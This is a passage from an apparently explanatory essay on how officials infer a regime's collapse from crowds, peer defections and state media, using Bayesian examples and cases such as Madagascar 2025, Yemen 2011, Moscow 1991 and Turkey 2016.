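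Casper and Tyson's model in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* links two coordination problems, in which citizens decide whether to protest against a leader and elites decide whether to join a coup against him. Each citizen knows something about the leader's weakness, and the protest combines what they know into a signal that all the elites can see.

The simple global game, in which a government's strength is the share of officials who must defect to bring it down, can show how large the overreaction may be. Suppose all officials have the deputy minister's payoffs, their private estimates of the government's strength are typically off by 0.1, and an estimate based on the crowd is typically off by 0.25. When the crowd suggests a strength of 0.52, the government falls if its true strength is below about 0.52, as it would without a crowd.

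If a larger crowd suggests a strength of only 0.32, each official should barely change her estimate, because her private information deserves 86% of the weight. An official who had put the strength at 0.60 should lower it to 0.56. But the level below which the government falls rises from 0.52 to 0.79, because each official knows that her colleagues have seen the same crowd and become readier to leave, and that they expect the same of her. A government with a true strength of 0.60 would have survived without the crowd, but it now falls because the crowd made it look much weaker than it was.

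A closed press can make a crowd more informative while reducing the number of people who hear about it. This could reconcile Casper and Tyson's finding that protests encourage coups more where the media are free with the idea that crowds reveal most in closed societies. East Germany had a closed press, but news of its protests still reached a large audience. Two activists secretly filmed the march of 9 October from a church tower, and West German television, which most East Germans could receive, soon broadcast the footage.

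Johnson and Thyne add that protests make foreign governments less likely to punish the leaders of a coup. Generals who act during mass protests often want to save the rest of the regime by removing its leader, as Egypt's generals did in February 2011. So even when an official correctly infers from a crowd that the president will fall, the demonstrators may not take over.

### Large campaigns and disloyal soldiers

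The best-known evidence from many countries is Stephan and Chenoweth's comparison of major campaigns between 1900 and 2006. In their 2008 article, 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of violent ones. *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the first chapter of their 2011 book on 323 campaigns, attributes the difference largely to participation, because peaceful campaigns are easier to join and greater numbers help to win over supporters of the regime, including members of the security forces. Levine, in notes on the book titled *Why Civil Resistance Works*, records that 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns brought defections from the security forces.

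Chenoweth popularised the "3.5% rule", which holds that governments do not survive once 3.5% of the population takes part at the peak of a campaign. Chenoweth's more cautious 2020 account recognised exceptions, including Bahrain, where the monarchy survived the mass protests of 2011. Governments can also fall to smaller crowds. In East Germany, 3.5% of the population was about 570,000 people, nearly twice Lohmann's figure for the largest Leipzig march. Officials in the middle of a crisis also cannot tell whether a crowd is the peak, because next week's may be larger.

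Several researchers have questioned the statistics. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's eight main models and found that in three of them the advantage of nonviolence could not be distinguished from chance. He suspected that the data left out peaceful campaigns that failed early, because they attract less attention than wars. Fabrice Lehoucq had found 13 missing campaigns in South America, and only three of the 11 nonviolent ones had succeeded. Dworschak also ran simulations on the most complete model that still showed a statistically significant advantage, and adding a single failed nonviolent campaign usually made that advantage insignificant. *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships* uses a newer data set with nearly three times as many nonviolent episodes as Chenoweth's, and many of the additional ones failed.

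Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reporting that Chenoweth and Stephan's book misstated some results in its own favour and that reasonable changes to the models weaken the rest. They do not claim that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan posted corrected tables in April 2026, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists their August working paper, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

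This dispute is mainly about whether violence works better than peaceful methods. An official watching a crowd cares more about how the number of participants affects success, and that effect held up better in Dworschak's replication. In the same model, a campaign with ten times as many participants had about 2.4 times the odds of success, other things being equal. But people also join campaigns that already look likely to win, and the failed campaigns missing from the data may have exaggerated this result too.

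Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026) found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely than violent ones to produce large-scale shifts in soldiers' loyalty, but only of some kinds. Soldiers who face unarmed crowds tend to shirk, voice support for the protesters or quit, while desertion and joining the other side are more common in armed conflicts. The study compared methods of protest, so it does not show how many demonstrators it takes to produce either reaction.

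*Updating Nonviolent Campaigns* reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has declined since 2001, and the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* states that governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010. An official who still assumes the old success rate of 53% would be likely to defect too early.

### Belarus in 2020

In August 2020 the Belarusian authorities announced that President Alexander Lukashenko had won about 80% of the vote. Police beat protesters and detained nearly 7,000 people within days. On 16 August a crowd that many reports put at about 200,000 filled the centre of Minsk. That was about a tenth of the city's population, not far below the share in Leipzig on 9 October 1989. Many of the marchers had never protested before. Workers at state factories went on strike and heckled Lukashenko to his face. By Lohmann's criteria, this was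 strong evidence against the government.

An ambassador and a former culture minister sided with the protesters, and a number of police officers resigned, but the commanders of the army, the police and the KGB security service stayed loyal to Lukashenko. Large Sunday marches continued into the autumn, but by then people expected them, and the police kept making mass arrests. The marches had died out by the winter. Lukashenko claimed a further term in January 2025.

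Officials in Minsk had other signals to weigh against the crowd. In late August the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, announced that he had formed a police reserve to help Lukashenko if necessary, and in September he promised a $1.5 billion loan. Leipzig's leaders, by contrast, had received Soviet advice not to use force. If a foreign patron's promise of police and money is four times as common in crises that governments survive as in those they don't, it cancels out a crowd with a likelihood ratio of 4, and a 20% estimate of collapse stays at 20%. Many Belarusian commanders were also responsible for the beatings and so, like the police commander, had little hope of a safe exit.

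The organisation of the security forces probably mattered too. Peace Science Digest summarises research in which security forces in an average country had a 76% chance of defecting if they were minimally specialised and a 14% chance if they were moderately specialised. Lukashenko had riot police and interior troops whose job was to control crowds, so he could leave most of the army out of it.

### Staged rallies and disputed counts

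Governments can assemble crowds of their own. If employers bus in their workers and take attendance, a rally of 100,000 is about equally likely whether or not the government is falling. Such a rally shows that managers and party branches still carry out instructions, but it is weak evidence of support. A staged rally is more informative when it goes wrong. On 21 December 1989, Ceaușescu's party assembled a huge crowd in Bucharest to cheer him, and people began to jeer. He fled the next day.

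Pictures of a rally may also mislead. In January 2026 Iranian state media broadcast what they called helicopter footage of a pro-government march. Iran International's *Iran state media rally video draws online doubts* (2026) reports that viewers saw the wind move the reporter's hair but not his clothes, and suspected that he had stood in front of a green screen. The reporter defended the footage. Iran International is an opposition-leaning channel based abroad, and the doubts it describes came from social media users, not a forensic examination. Officials in Tehran could check the streets themselves, but provincial officials had more difficulty checking because the authorities had shut down most of the internet.

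Even honest observers disagree about the size of a crowd, because they usually multiply its area by an estimated density. A plaza of 50,000 square metres holds 100,000 people at two per square metre and 200,000 at four. After the Million Man March in Washington in 1995, the National Park Service estimated 400,000 people, while the organisers claimed well over a million.

Errors in crowd counts matter less if the same observer counts the same way every week. If police always report a third of the real number, their figures will still show a crowd tripling, and in Lohmann's theory, officials should watch for that change. But if state radio reports 20,000 and a foreign station 200,000, even an official who saw the square herself cannot be sure what her colleagues in other cities believe, so the crowd does less to help them act together.

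Even an accurate count leaves out the ties between protesters and the security forces. In a 2022 model by Chenoweth and colleagues, even small campaigns that targeted the regime's least loyal supporters produced more defections than campaigns that relied on numbers. Two hundred relatives of police officers outside a headquarters might therefore worry a minister more than 50,000 students across the city.

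## Defections by colleagues

A peer defection is a defection by someone from the same elite as the official watching, such as a fellow minister or general. A crowd can suggest that soldiers might disobey, but when the commander of an armoured unit announces that his men have changed sides, officials no longer have to guess whether that unit will obey.

Other events can look like peer defections. A minister who resigns gives up his office, and with it most of what he could have brought to the challengers. A colleague who goes into exile is out of the government's reach, so he risks less than one who turns against it while still in office. An officer who refuses a single order, such as one to fire on a crowd, may still accept the government's authority afterwards. A rumour that a general has changed sides requires nothing of the general and may be fabricated. Any of these may come before a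 real defection, and officials often have only hours to decide which they are seeing.

### Why a colleague's move carries so much weight

A defecting colleague usually knows things that crowds and currency traders do not, such as which brigades are short of fuel and who has stopped answering the president's calls. He also stakes his career and perhaps his life on his judgement. Unlike a falling share price, his defection directly weakens the government, which loses whatever he controlled.

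The example of ten officials counted only this last effect, and the deputy minister, who breaks even at 48%, waited for four defections. Without any other effect, her estimate after two defections would be 30%. If each defection is also evidence of hidden weakness, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and the two colleagues judged the situation independently, her estimate rises to 63% and she leaves. If the second colleague followed the first, his departure adds no new evidence, so her estimate is 46% and she waits for a third defection.

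If a defector is trying to pick the winner, his departure also shows that he puts the government's chance of falling above his break-even point. The police commander breaks even at 75%, so his defection would mean he thinks that chance is above 75%. A politician who would lose little from a failed defection might break even at 24%. The deputy minister, whose break-even point is higher, could agree with that politician's estimate and still be right to stay.

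### Madagascar, October 2025

In Madagascar, the president lost power three days after a military unit turned against him. A timeline in Newsday (2025) begins on 25 September 2025, when young people started protesting over water and power cuts. Security forces used tear gas and rubber bullets, and the United Nations said that at least 22 people died in the early days. On 29 September President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his prime minister and the whole cabinet, but the protests grew. On 8 October he offered talks, and the protesters refused to meet a government that killed its people. By then, an official in the capital, Antananarivo, had seen two weeks of unrest and two failed concessions, but no military unit had broken ranks.

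On Saturday 11 October soldiers of CAPSAT, an army unit based on the southern edge of Madagascar's capital, left their barracks and called on the security forces to "refuse orders to shoot". Their commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, went further. He asked other soldiers to close their gates, ignore their superiors and wait for CAPSAT's instructions, according to Africanews' *Madagascar* (2025), which would have put them under a new command. He also wanted them to stop planes from leaving the country.

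The unit clashed with gendarmes (military police) and then drove into the city. Its armoured vehicles escorted protesters to the Place du 13 Mai, a square that the security forces had closed off and that Malagasy people associate with earlier uprisings. There the colonel called on Rajoelina to resign. His defection was very risky, and it was also a public signal because thousands of people saw that nobody had stopped him.

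On Sunday CAPSAT's officers claimed in a video that all orders to the armed forces would now come from their headquarters. That was easy to claim, and the new prime minister had said on Saturday evening that the government "remains firm". But the armed forces minister then attended a ceremony to install General Demosthene Pikulas, CAPSAT's choice, as chief of the army staff. "I give him my blessing," he said, as Connor (2025) reported in *Madagascar* for the German broadcaster DW. The ceremony was better evidence than the video, because the minister could have used Rajoelina's authority to reject the appointment but didn't. It doesn't prove that he had changed sides willingly, since armed men now controlled much of the army's command.

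The presidency insisted that day that Rajoelina was still in the country and managing its affairs. On Monday he said on social media, from a place he would not name, that he had escaped a plot to kill him. On Thursday he confirmed that he had left the country days earlier (The Standard, *Impeached president confirms he fled Madagascar*, 2025). The presidency's statement was therefore either false when issued or soon out of date. Officials who relied on it lost time while their colleagues were making terms with the colonel.

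On Tuesday Rajoelina dissolved the National Assembly by decree, but its members met anyway, and 130 of them voted to impeach him, well above the two-thirds they needed. His coalition had won about half the seats in 2024, so many of the 130 must have been his supporters. Minutes later Randrianirina announced that the army had taken power. *Madagascar protests* (Taha, 2025) describes how he suspended several institutions, including the High Constitutional Court, which nevertheless invited him to act as head of state. He took the oath on 17 October.

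Some of these defections were much stronger evidence than others. Suppose an official put the chance of collapse at 25% on Friday, and that an armed unit in the capital joins protesters in 30% of collapses but only 3% of recoveries. CAPSAT's move would have raised her estimate to 77%, above even the police commander's break-even point. The 130 deputies voted three days later, when the president had gone and soldiers were on the streets, so they risked little. Their votes provided some legal cover for the takeover but gave her almost no new information about who would win.

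CAPSAT had also mutinied in 2009, in the uprising that first brought Rajoelina to power. A second mutiny was therefore less surprising than one by a unit with a clean record, which should lower its likelihood ratio somewhat. But every officer knew that a president had fallen the last time CAPSAT mutinied, and knew that the others remembered it too. This precedent probably made it easier for them to expect one another to give way. That fits Little's model, in which failed coups have the opposite effect and teach officers that nobody will follow.

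The protesters cheered the takeover and then came under military rule. ADF's *Madagascar Faces Uncertain Future Under Military Rule* (2026) quotes the researchers Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell, who argue that many coups serve to contain revolutionary demands. Randrianirina appointed a largely civilian cabinet to govern alongside a military committee for up to two years, according to *Madagascar* (2025) by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that monitors democracy. An official who left Rajoelina on 11 October out of sympathy with the protesters had left the losing side, but would have had little reason to foresee who would win.

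### Yemen, 2011

Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, held on for months after General Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar, one of his closest allies for decades, broke with him in March 2011. On 18 March gunmen killed about 50 protesters in the capital, Sanaa. Some ministers and ambassadors resigned, and Saleh dismissed his cabinet. On 21 March al-Ahmar, who commanded the First Armoured Division, declared his support for the protesters and sent troops to guard their camp. Other generals, more ambassadors and the head of the Hashid, Saleh's own tribal confederation, followed within hours.

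The defections stopped at Saleh's family, though they had looked like the start of a complete cascade. His son Ahmed commanded the Republican Guard, the best-equipped part of the army, and his nephew Yahya had day-to-day control of a large paramilitary police force. Neither could expect much from a new government. Their tanks faced Ali Mohsen's in the streets of Sanaa, and the defence minister announced that the army still backed the president. Saleh repeatedly agreed to a transfer of power proposed by neighbouring Gulf states, then refused to sign. In June a bomb in his palace mosque badly wounded him, and he spent more than three months in Saudi Arabia before returning. He signed in November, in return for immunity from prosecution, and formally left office in February 2012.

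The officials who defected on 21 March were right that Saleh would go, but they first had to survive eleven months in a divided capital. His vice president, Abd Rabbuh Mansur Hadi, stayed with him throughout and replaced him. The payoff table has no column for a president who leaves by agreement and hands over to a loyal deputy, a case where staying can be more rewarding than defecting.

Ali Mohsen's rank made his defection important, but Yemeni insiders had reason to discount it a little. He and Saleh's son Ahmed had been rivals for the succession, and he stood to lose if the family kept power, so he had a motive to defect even if he thought the protesters would probably fail. The other defections that day were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because several of the officers who followed him were his associates and their announcements were partly the result of a single decision.

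CAPSAT was a much smaller force than Ali Mohsen's division, but nobody fought it for long. The decisive difference was probably that Rajoelina had no son or nephew commanding a large force that would fight for him. Officials judging a defection need to look at the units that have not defected, and especially at who commands them.

### What researchers know about defectors

Most of the systematic evidence is about politicians, who leave better records than generals. Reuter and Szakonyi (2019), in *Elite Defection under Autocracy*, used the registration records of candidates in Russia's regional elections from 1999 to 2016 to study defection from United Russia, the party that supports Vladimir Putin. They looked for people who had run for United Russia and then ran again in the same region within six years. They counted anyone who ran the second time as an independent or for another party as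 a defector.

Of the remaining 4,291 pairs of candidacies, 320 (7.5%) ended in defection. A research assistant had searched for news about each suspected defector, and Reuter and Szakonyi removed 21 cases in which the party seemed to have pushed the person out. Some of those people may have been real defectors, because Russian politicians who want to leave often wait for the party to expel them, which looks better in public.

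United Russia candidates were more likely to leave the party if they ran a private firm or had previously won a seat as an independent. They were less likely to leave if they had won their first race for the party, stood high on its list or worked for the government. The estimated chance of defection was 12% for candidates who had to win a district in their own name and 2.5% for other candidates, after accounting for their past election results. Defections were also more common in regions where United Russia shared leadership posts with the opposition, which won its rivals' cooperation but left fewer rewards for its own members.

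Reuter and Szakonyi attribute these defections to uncertainty about spoils and to politicians' ability to prosper without the party. In the payoff table, politicians with a business or a following of their own have lower break-even points because they lose less if their defection fails. Their defection is therefore weaker evidence that the government is in trouble than the defection of an official who depends on it for everything. The base rate also matters. If 40 ruling-party members of a regional assembly run again, about three can be expected to defect in an ordinary election cycle, and defections at that rate had little effect on Putin.

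Del Río's cross-national study of deputies and ministers measures how many of them left. Earlier research had mostly recorded only whether a prominent figure defected, so one departure counted the same as a hundred. He argues that a would-be defector faces two coordination problems, because she needs to know whether other elites will join her and whether voters will support her. Defections were more common where the ruling party had weak internal organization and relied on many factions. An official in such a party should interpret a single factional walkout cautiously, since factions there walk out fairly often.

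Del Río argues in *Under pressure?*, a later work on mass protests, that politicians defect when they see a chance to turn unrest into votes. Del Río's *Economic crisis and democratization* extends the data to more than 28,000 politicians in 18 countries to test the common belief that economic crises lead to democracy by splitting the elite.

*Who Defects?* (Hale and Colton 2017) studies ordinary voters. Hale and Colton interviewed the same Russians in 2008, when United Russia was at its strongest, and again after the winter of 2011 to 2012, when its support had dropped sharply. In a summary of the work, they write that people left not only because their opinions changed but also because they saw others leaving. Early defectors tended to be younger and less exposed to social pressure, and they thought from the start that fewer people supported the regime. They also had less information of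 their own and relied more on other people to interpret events. Neither the media, including social media, nor enthusiasm for democracy had much to do with the defections.

These last findings cast doubt on the idea that early defectors are especially well informed. In Russia, the voters who defected early were poorly informed, and Putin still won the presidential election of March 2012. The same may not hold for elites. A voter who stops supporting a party risks very little, so even an uninformed voter may go first, whereas a general who defects on a hunch may be shot. None of these studies tests this difference, because none follows commanders during a crisis. The findings about deputies may have little bearing on colonels, since a deputy who changes party usually risks only a seat.

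### Judging a particular defection

Officials notice a defector's rank first, and rank matters because senior people know more and others obey them. But a senior official who commands no one changes the balance of forces very little, as in Capozza's model. The defections of Yemen's ambassadors made headlines in March 2011, but Saleh could easily replace the ambassadors but not Ali Mohsen's division.

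A surprising defection can be stronger evidence of collapse than a defection by someone of higher rank. Suppose that a minister who has criticised the president for years would defect in 40% of crises that end in collapse and 20% of those the regime survives. His defection is twice as likely in a collapse, so it raises a 20% estimate of collapse to 33%. If a loyalist who owes the president his career would defect in only 12% of collapses but 2% of recoveries, his defection is six times as likely in a collapse and raises the same estimate to 60%. Newspapers may still give the critic more coverage because he is better known.

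A loyalist can also have a private reason to leave. In Afghanistan, General Momin broke with Najibullah after the president had tried to remove him from his post, so staying no longer offered him much. A colleague's departure is weaker evidence that the regime is losing if he was about to be dismissed or arrested, even if he says he left for the good of the nation.

Elites infer more from a defection when the defector was not close to known dissenters. A loyal general can dismiss the departure of the opposition's old friends as expected. He will find it harder to dismiss the departure of a man who was at military academy with him, has the same patrons and commanded the same brigade. The government's chances would probably have to fall to about the same level before either man would leave. If the colleague has gone, he must think they are already below that level.

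### How rare defections are, and how many leave no trace

Sinanoglu argues in *Elite Defection Under Polarization* that defections are less frequent than researchers usually assume, and that elites often stay put even when public money runs short or the country is unstable. In yearly data on 25 electoral autocracies from 1993 to 2023, Sinanoglu finds fewer defections where politics is more polarised. Interviews with Turkish politicians suggest this is because defectors feared intimidation and the loss of their friends, much as Kuran's idea of reputational pressure would predict among loyalists.

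This is consistent with del Río's finding that defections rise in economic downturns. If the share of politicians who leave doubled from 3% to 6%, the effect would be large, but 94% would still stay. Polarised governments may also punish disloyalty more harshly, so the loss of friends may not be the whole explanation.

Open defections by senior colleagues are rare, so their absence is weak evidence that a regime will survive. Suppose a senior colleague defects in only 20% of crises that end in collapse and in 2% of the others. A defection then has a likelihood ratio of 10, but the absence of one lowers a 20% estimate of the chance of collapse only to 17%. An official who waits for a colleague to go first may see no defection before the government falls.

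The historical record probably makes defections look more powerful than they are, because failed ones are easier to hide. A government that catches a general in time can announce that he has retired or stolen money, since news of his defection might encourage others. If the government survives, its archives stay closed. No study seems to have measured how many defections are hidden this way, so the numbers below, which describe 100 crises, are invented.

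| | Government falls (20 crises) | Government survives (80 crises) |
|---|---|---|
| Defection on record | 10 | 4 |
| Defection hidden | 0 | 8 |
| No defection | 10 | 68 |

Recorded defections occur in 50% of collapses and 5% of recoveries, a ratio of 10, so a defection would raise the deputy minister's estimate of the chance of collapse from 20% to 71%. If hidden defections are counted too, defections occur in 15% of recoveries. The ratio then falls to 3.3 and the estimate rises only to 45%, which is not quite high enough for the deputy minister to leave.

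Whether she should make this correction depends on how she heard the news. If the general announced his defection on the radio, the government has already failed to hide it, and the higher ratio is right. If a friend in the intelligence service told her in confidence, the defection is of a kind that governments often manage to hide, and the lower ratio is safer.

Reuter and Szakonyi's data contain a similar gap. Of 19,131 United Russia candidacies, 14,818 were by people who did not run again in the period the study could follow. Some had retired or moved to other offices, and others may have left in disgust without saying so. If one in ten of the 14,818 had left in disgust, they would have outnumbered the 320 recorded defectors by more than four to one. The study examines these people's later careers where it can, but an election register does not record why someone did not run again.

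Some failed defections are too public to hide. On 30 April 2019 Venezuela's opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, appeared near an air base in Caracas with a small group of soldiers and called on the army to rise against Nicolás Maduro. The head of the intelligence service, Manuel Cristopher Figuera, broke with Maduro. American officials said that the defence minister and the head of the supreme court had agreed to do the same, but neither did, and the defence minister appeared on television beside loyal officers. Figuera fled abroad. He had better information than almost anyone in the country and had risked his life on the expectation that Maduro would fall, but Maduro stayed in power for more than six years afterwards.

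## State media that waver or change hands

Juan Guaidó announced his April 2019 uprising at dawn in a Twitter video. Naunihal Singh, the political scientist who wrote *Seizing Power*, thought this was a basic mistake. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed*, he pointed out that few people read Twitter at five in the morning, and that an officer who followed Guaidó's account risked the attention of state intelligence. He estimated that a viral tweet reaches 2% of the population over five days, whereas a national broadcast reaches the whole army at once. An officer who sees the tweet also cannot tell how many colleagues have seen it, Singh says in an interview quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019).

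State media are the broadcasters, newspapers and news agencies that a government controls. In a crisis, officials keep the television on in their offices and know that their colleagues are doing the same, so a change on the main channel becomes common knowledge within minutes. This rarely happens with a general's private remarks or a transfer of money. Officials can also see when a leader stays off the air. Maduro did not appear on television for about twelve hours after Guaidó's video, and Singh thought this made him look weak.

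State media can soften their line, their staff can openly break with the government, or challengers can seize the station. East German television softened its line in October 1989, and on the 30th it ended *Der schwarze Kanal*, a programme whose presenter had spent almost thirty years attacking West German television. Party officials knew the programme and could be sure that the others had noticed, but the reason for its end was less clear. Editors may soften their line because they doubt that the government will last, but Krenz's new leadership also wanted to seem more open.

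Open protest by state media staff is better evidence of what they believe than of who will win, because they take a personal risk by protesting but the government can replace them. In August 2020, employees of Belarus's state broadcaster went on strike, and a morning programme showed an empty studio. Lukashenko brought in Russian television crews and stayed in power.

The seizure of a state broadcaster shows that the government could not defend a building it had strong reason to guard. But a company of soldiers can hold a studio while the rest of the army does nothing, so the seizure's value as a signal depends largely on what the soldiers broadcast and when. The takeover broadcast in Madagascar came after the president had fled, and by then officials had little to learn from it.

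### Coups as coordination games

Singh thinks each officer in a coup mainly wants to be on the same side as the other officers. Singh disagrees with Edward Luttwak's handbook, which treats a coup like a battle that the more competent side is likely to win, and with writers who treat it like an election in which officers back the side they agree with.

Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on data about 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. Seven of its eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the Ghanaian officers said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they backed. They chose the side more likely to win, out of self-interest and a sense of responsibility for their soldiers.

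Singh bases his theory on a game called the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to go out together but prefer different places. Suppose a commander who favours the government gets 3 if he and another commander both back it, 2 if they both back the coup, and 0 if they take opposite sides and their men have to fight. If *q* is the chance that the other commander backs the coup, supporting the government is worth 3(1 − *q*) and joining the coup is worth 2*q*, so he does better by joining if *q* is above 60%. A commander with the opposite politics, who gets 3 if they both back the coup and 2 if they both back the government, does better by joining if *q* is above 40%. Their politics affect their choices only when *q* is between 40% and 60%.

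Plotters try to raise *q* for everyone at once by announcing that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact". Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's *Seizing Power* describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has joined. Asking for support would reveal that the plotters still need it. "What you say is 'We've already won,'" Singh told the New York Times, as quoted by the Kellogg Institute. The claim is usually false at first, but it comes true if enough officers expect one another to believe it.

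Who makes the announcement also matters. Singh told WNYC that people believe a general who shows his face, because he would do so only if he expected to succeed. As an invented example, suppose plotters seize the main station in 80% of coups that succeed and 50% of those that fail. A seizure would then raise an official's estimate of the coup's chances from 50% to 62%. If a general who commands troops reads the statement under his own name in 40% of successes and 10% of failures, his appearance would raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

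Niger's coup of July 2023 closely followed the pattern Singh describes. Officers announced on national television that they had removed President Mohamed Bazoum. The next day the army command declared its support for them and said it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between the country's forces.

According to Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), Singh counts a coup as successful if it displaces the government for at least a week and the new government is substantively different. In his data, senior officers' attempts succeed more often than junior officers' attempts, and attempts are more likely to succeed in countries where earlier ones did. Singh argues that officers find a general's claim to control the army easier to believe, and that past successes lead them to expect another.

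### Loyalty, arrests and rank

One of Singh's own cases seems to count against his argument. In Ghana in 1967, plotters against the ruling National Liberation Council gained control of outgoing messages and caused enough confusion to discourage senior officers from resisting. Mid-level officers loyal to the government then confronted and arrested the plotters. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz concludes that loyalty prevailed over messaging. The broadcast did keep senior officers out of the way, by Singh's account, but the case shows that a few officers who ignore a broadcast can still end a coup if they can reach its leaders.

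Rabinowitz also suggests that soldiers may let plotters into the studio, or believe what they say there, because they already think the government has no right to rule. Several coups against Jerry Rawlings's junta in Ghana failed, perhaps because the junta was popular, but Singh does not examine them.

Sutton raises a different problem, which is that senior officers also command more troops and weapons. In Gabon, a lieutenant and a few soldiers seized the state radio in January 2019 and called for an uprising, but security forces retook the station within hours. In August 2023, about a dozen officers announced the end of the regime on Gabonese television, and the regime fell. Their leader, a general, commanded the Republican Guard. His coup was more believable than the lieutenant's, but he also had the guard's weapons, so either could explain why he succeeded.

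The interviews also have a weakness, because a former officer has reason to say that he changed sides to protect his men rather than admit to ambition or political motives. Orbach adds that Singh's sample leaves out coups before 1950, including two in which beliefs mattered greatly. In Japan in February 1936, some senior officers sympathized with a rebellion by junior officers until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered them to suppress it. In Germany in July 1944, the officers who tried to kill Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them. They failed to take the radio stations, and when Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even some of their supporters deserted.

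The two-commander game can account for strong political beliefs. If a commander gets 9 when both back the government and only 1 when both back the coup, he should join the coup only if *q* is above 90%. Singh's claim that politics hardly matters therefore holds only if officers think a split army would be much worse than a government they dislike. In Ghana, most of them apparently did.

### Moscow, August 1991

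On 19 August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, announced a state of emergency after confining Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. They controlled central television, which broadcast the ballet *Swan Lake*, but they did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic. According to Euronews' *30 years since the failed August coup* (2021), Yeltsin's closest associate tried to dissuade him from provoking the troops outside his headquarters. Yeltsin climbed onto one of their tanks anyway and urged people to resist. Some of the troops joined the protesters.

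The plotters then held a televised press conference, at which they sweated and stuttered. Some of their hands trembled, according to The Independent. Singh advises plotters to use their control of television to make victory look inevitable. These plotters controlled the country's main channel, but their broadcast showed Soviet officers that they were frightened.

That evening *Vremya*, the main news programme, carried a report by Sergei Medvedev that showed Yeltsin on the tank and people building barricades, and told viewers about Yeltsin's appeal. Medvedev lost his job for it, got it back on Wednesday and presented the programme on Thursday. A recollection in The Moscow Times (2011) instead credits a young newsreader who put out an unauthorised report on the three o'clock news, and describes its "tremendous snowball effect". The two accounts may describe different broadcasts. In both, staff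 took advantage of a lapse in the plotters' supervision.

The pictures from *Vremya* were more informative because they appeared on the plotters' own channel. CNN also had a reporter inside Yeltsin's headquarters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Television Yeltsin’s Avenue to the People*, but foreign journalists would have reported his defiance whether or not the coup was failing. Suppose they do so in 90% of coups that fail and 80% of those that succeed. An officer who thought the coup had a 50% chance of failing should raise his estimate to 53%. If state television shows the same defiance in 30% of failures and 5% of successes, he should raise it from 50% to 86%.

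The next day, soldiers and their officers answered journalists' questions on *Vesti*, the Russian republic's news programme. *Tanks on the Moscow Streets*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, calls this an early sign of the insubordination that followed. Up to 200,000 people rallied that day.

Orbach summarises Singh's view that the plotters had much more power than Yeltsin but lost because of what people believed. Yeltsin's side spread misinformation that officers and soldiers were abandoning the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and cancelled the attack on his headquarters at the last moment. The case supports Singh's view well because the top commanders had backed the coup, so neither rank nor force explains its failure. But it does not show that the broadcasts were decisive, because the crowd around the building would have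 made an assault bloody, and the commanders might have hesitated to kill so many people even if nobody had seen Yeltsin on television.

### Turkey, July 2016

Plotters in the Turkish army began their coup at about 10 p.m. on 15 July 2016, sending tanks to the Istanbul bridges and raiding the army's headquarters and the state broadcaster, TRT. The Intercept's *Turkey’s President Survives Coup Attempt* (2016) reports that they forced a presenter to read a statement claiming control of the country. The statement was issued in the name of a "Peace at Home Council", and no officer put his name or face to it. Singh told WNYC that the choice of a newsreader lacked credibility.

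The government was already answering on other channels. Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey*, say that the prime minister called the events an insurrection on a mainstream news network at about 11 p.m. Just after midnight, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke by video call on CNN Türk, a private channel. The presenter held her phone up to the camera and a microphone to its speaker, according to Middle East Eye's *A military coup foiled by FaceTime with Erdogan*. Erdoğan asked people to go out into the squares and take back Istanbul's airport. The plotters later raided CNN Türk, but by then viewers had seen that he was free and still giving orders.

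It helped Erdoğan that his party had often attacked CNN Türk's owner, because an undecided officer could not dismiss the broadcast as he might have dismissed one on a loyal channel. Esen and Gumuscu think the broadcast made the president's secularist opponents much less likely to support the coup. TRT was not among the country's most-watched networks, according to The Washington Institute.

The call probably did less by itself than its fame suggests. Party members were already gathering at their local offices when Erdoğan spoke. In a survey in Istanbul later that month, 57% of the people who had gone out before his appeal belonged to his party. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Turkey Has Had Lots of Coups* blames the coup's failure on the plotters' incompetence, above all their failure to arrest the president and prime minister. That explanation is hard to separate from the effect of the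 call, because Erdoğan could not have made the call if the plotters had caught him. The plotters were also mostly brigadiers and colonels, and the top commanders refused to support them.

Orbach concludes that Singh's emphasis on the broadcast is a little dated, since the plotters seized a major station and lost. Singh can reply that they left other channels on the air and delivered a poor message. But if every failed broadcast can be blamed on a poor message, no case could count against the theory. A fairer test would have independent judges rate the quality of each takeover statement without knowing how the coup ended.

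### Why a ruler may want freer media

In 1964 Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and the public learned of it only afterwards. When hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991, partly free media let his supporters start protesting the same evening. Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, use this contrast to introduce a model in which free media make protests against a ruler more likely but help him survive a coup.

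In the model, a ruler is either good or bad. He decides how free the media will be before he knows what they will discover. An officer then decides whether to attempt a coup. Citizens may protest to remove a bad ruler if there has been no coup, or to restore a good one if there has.

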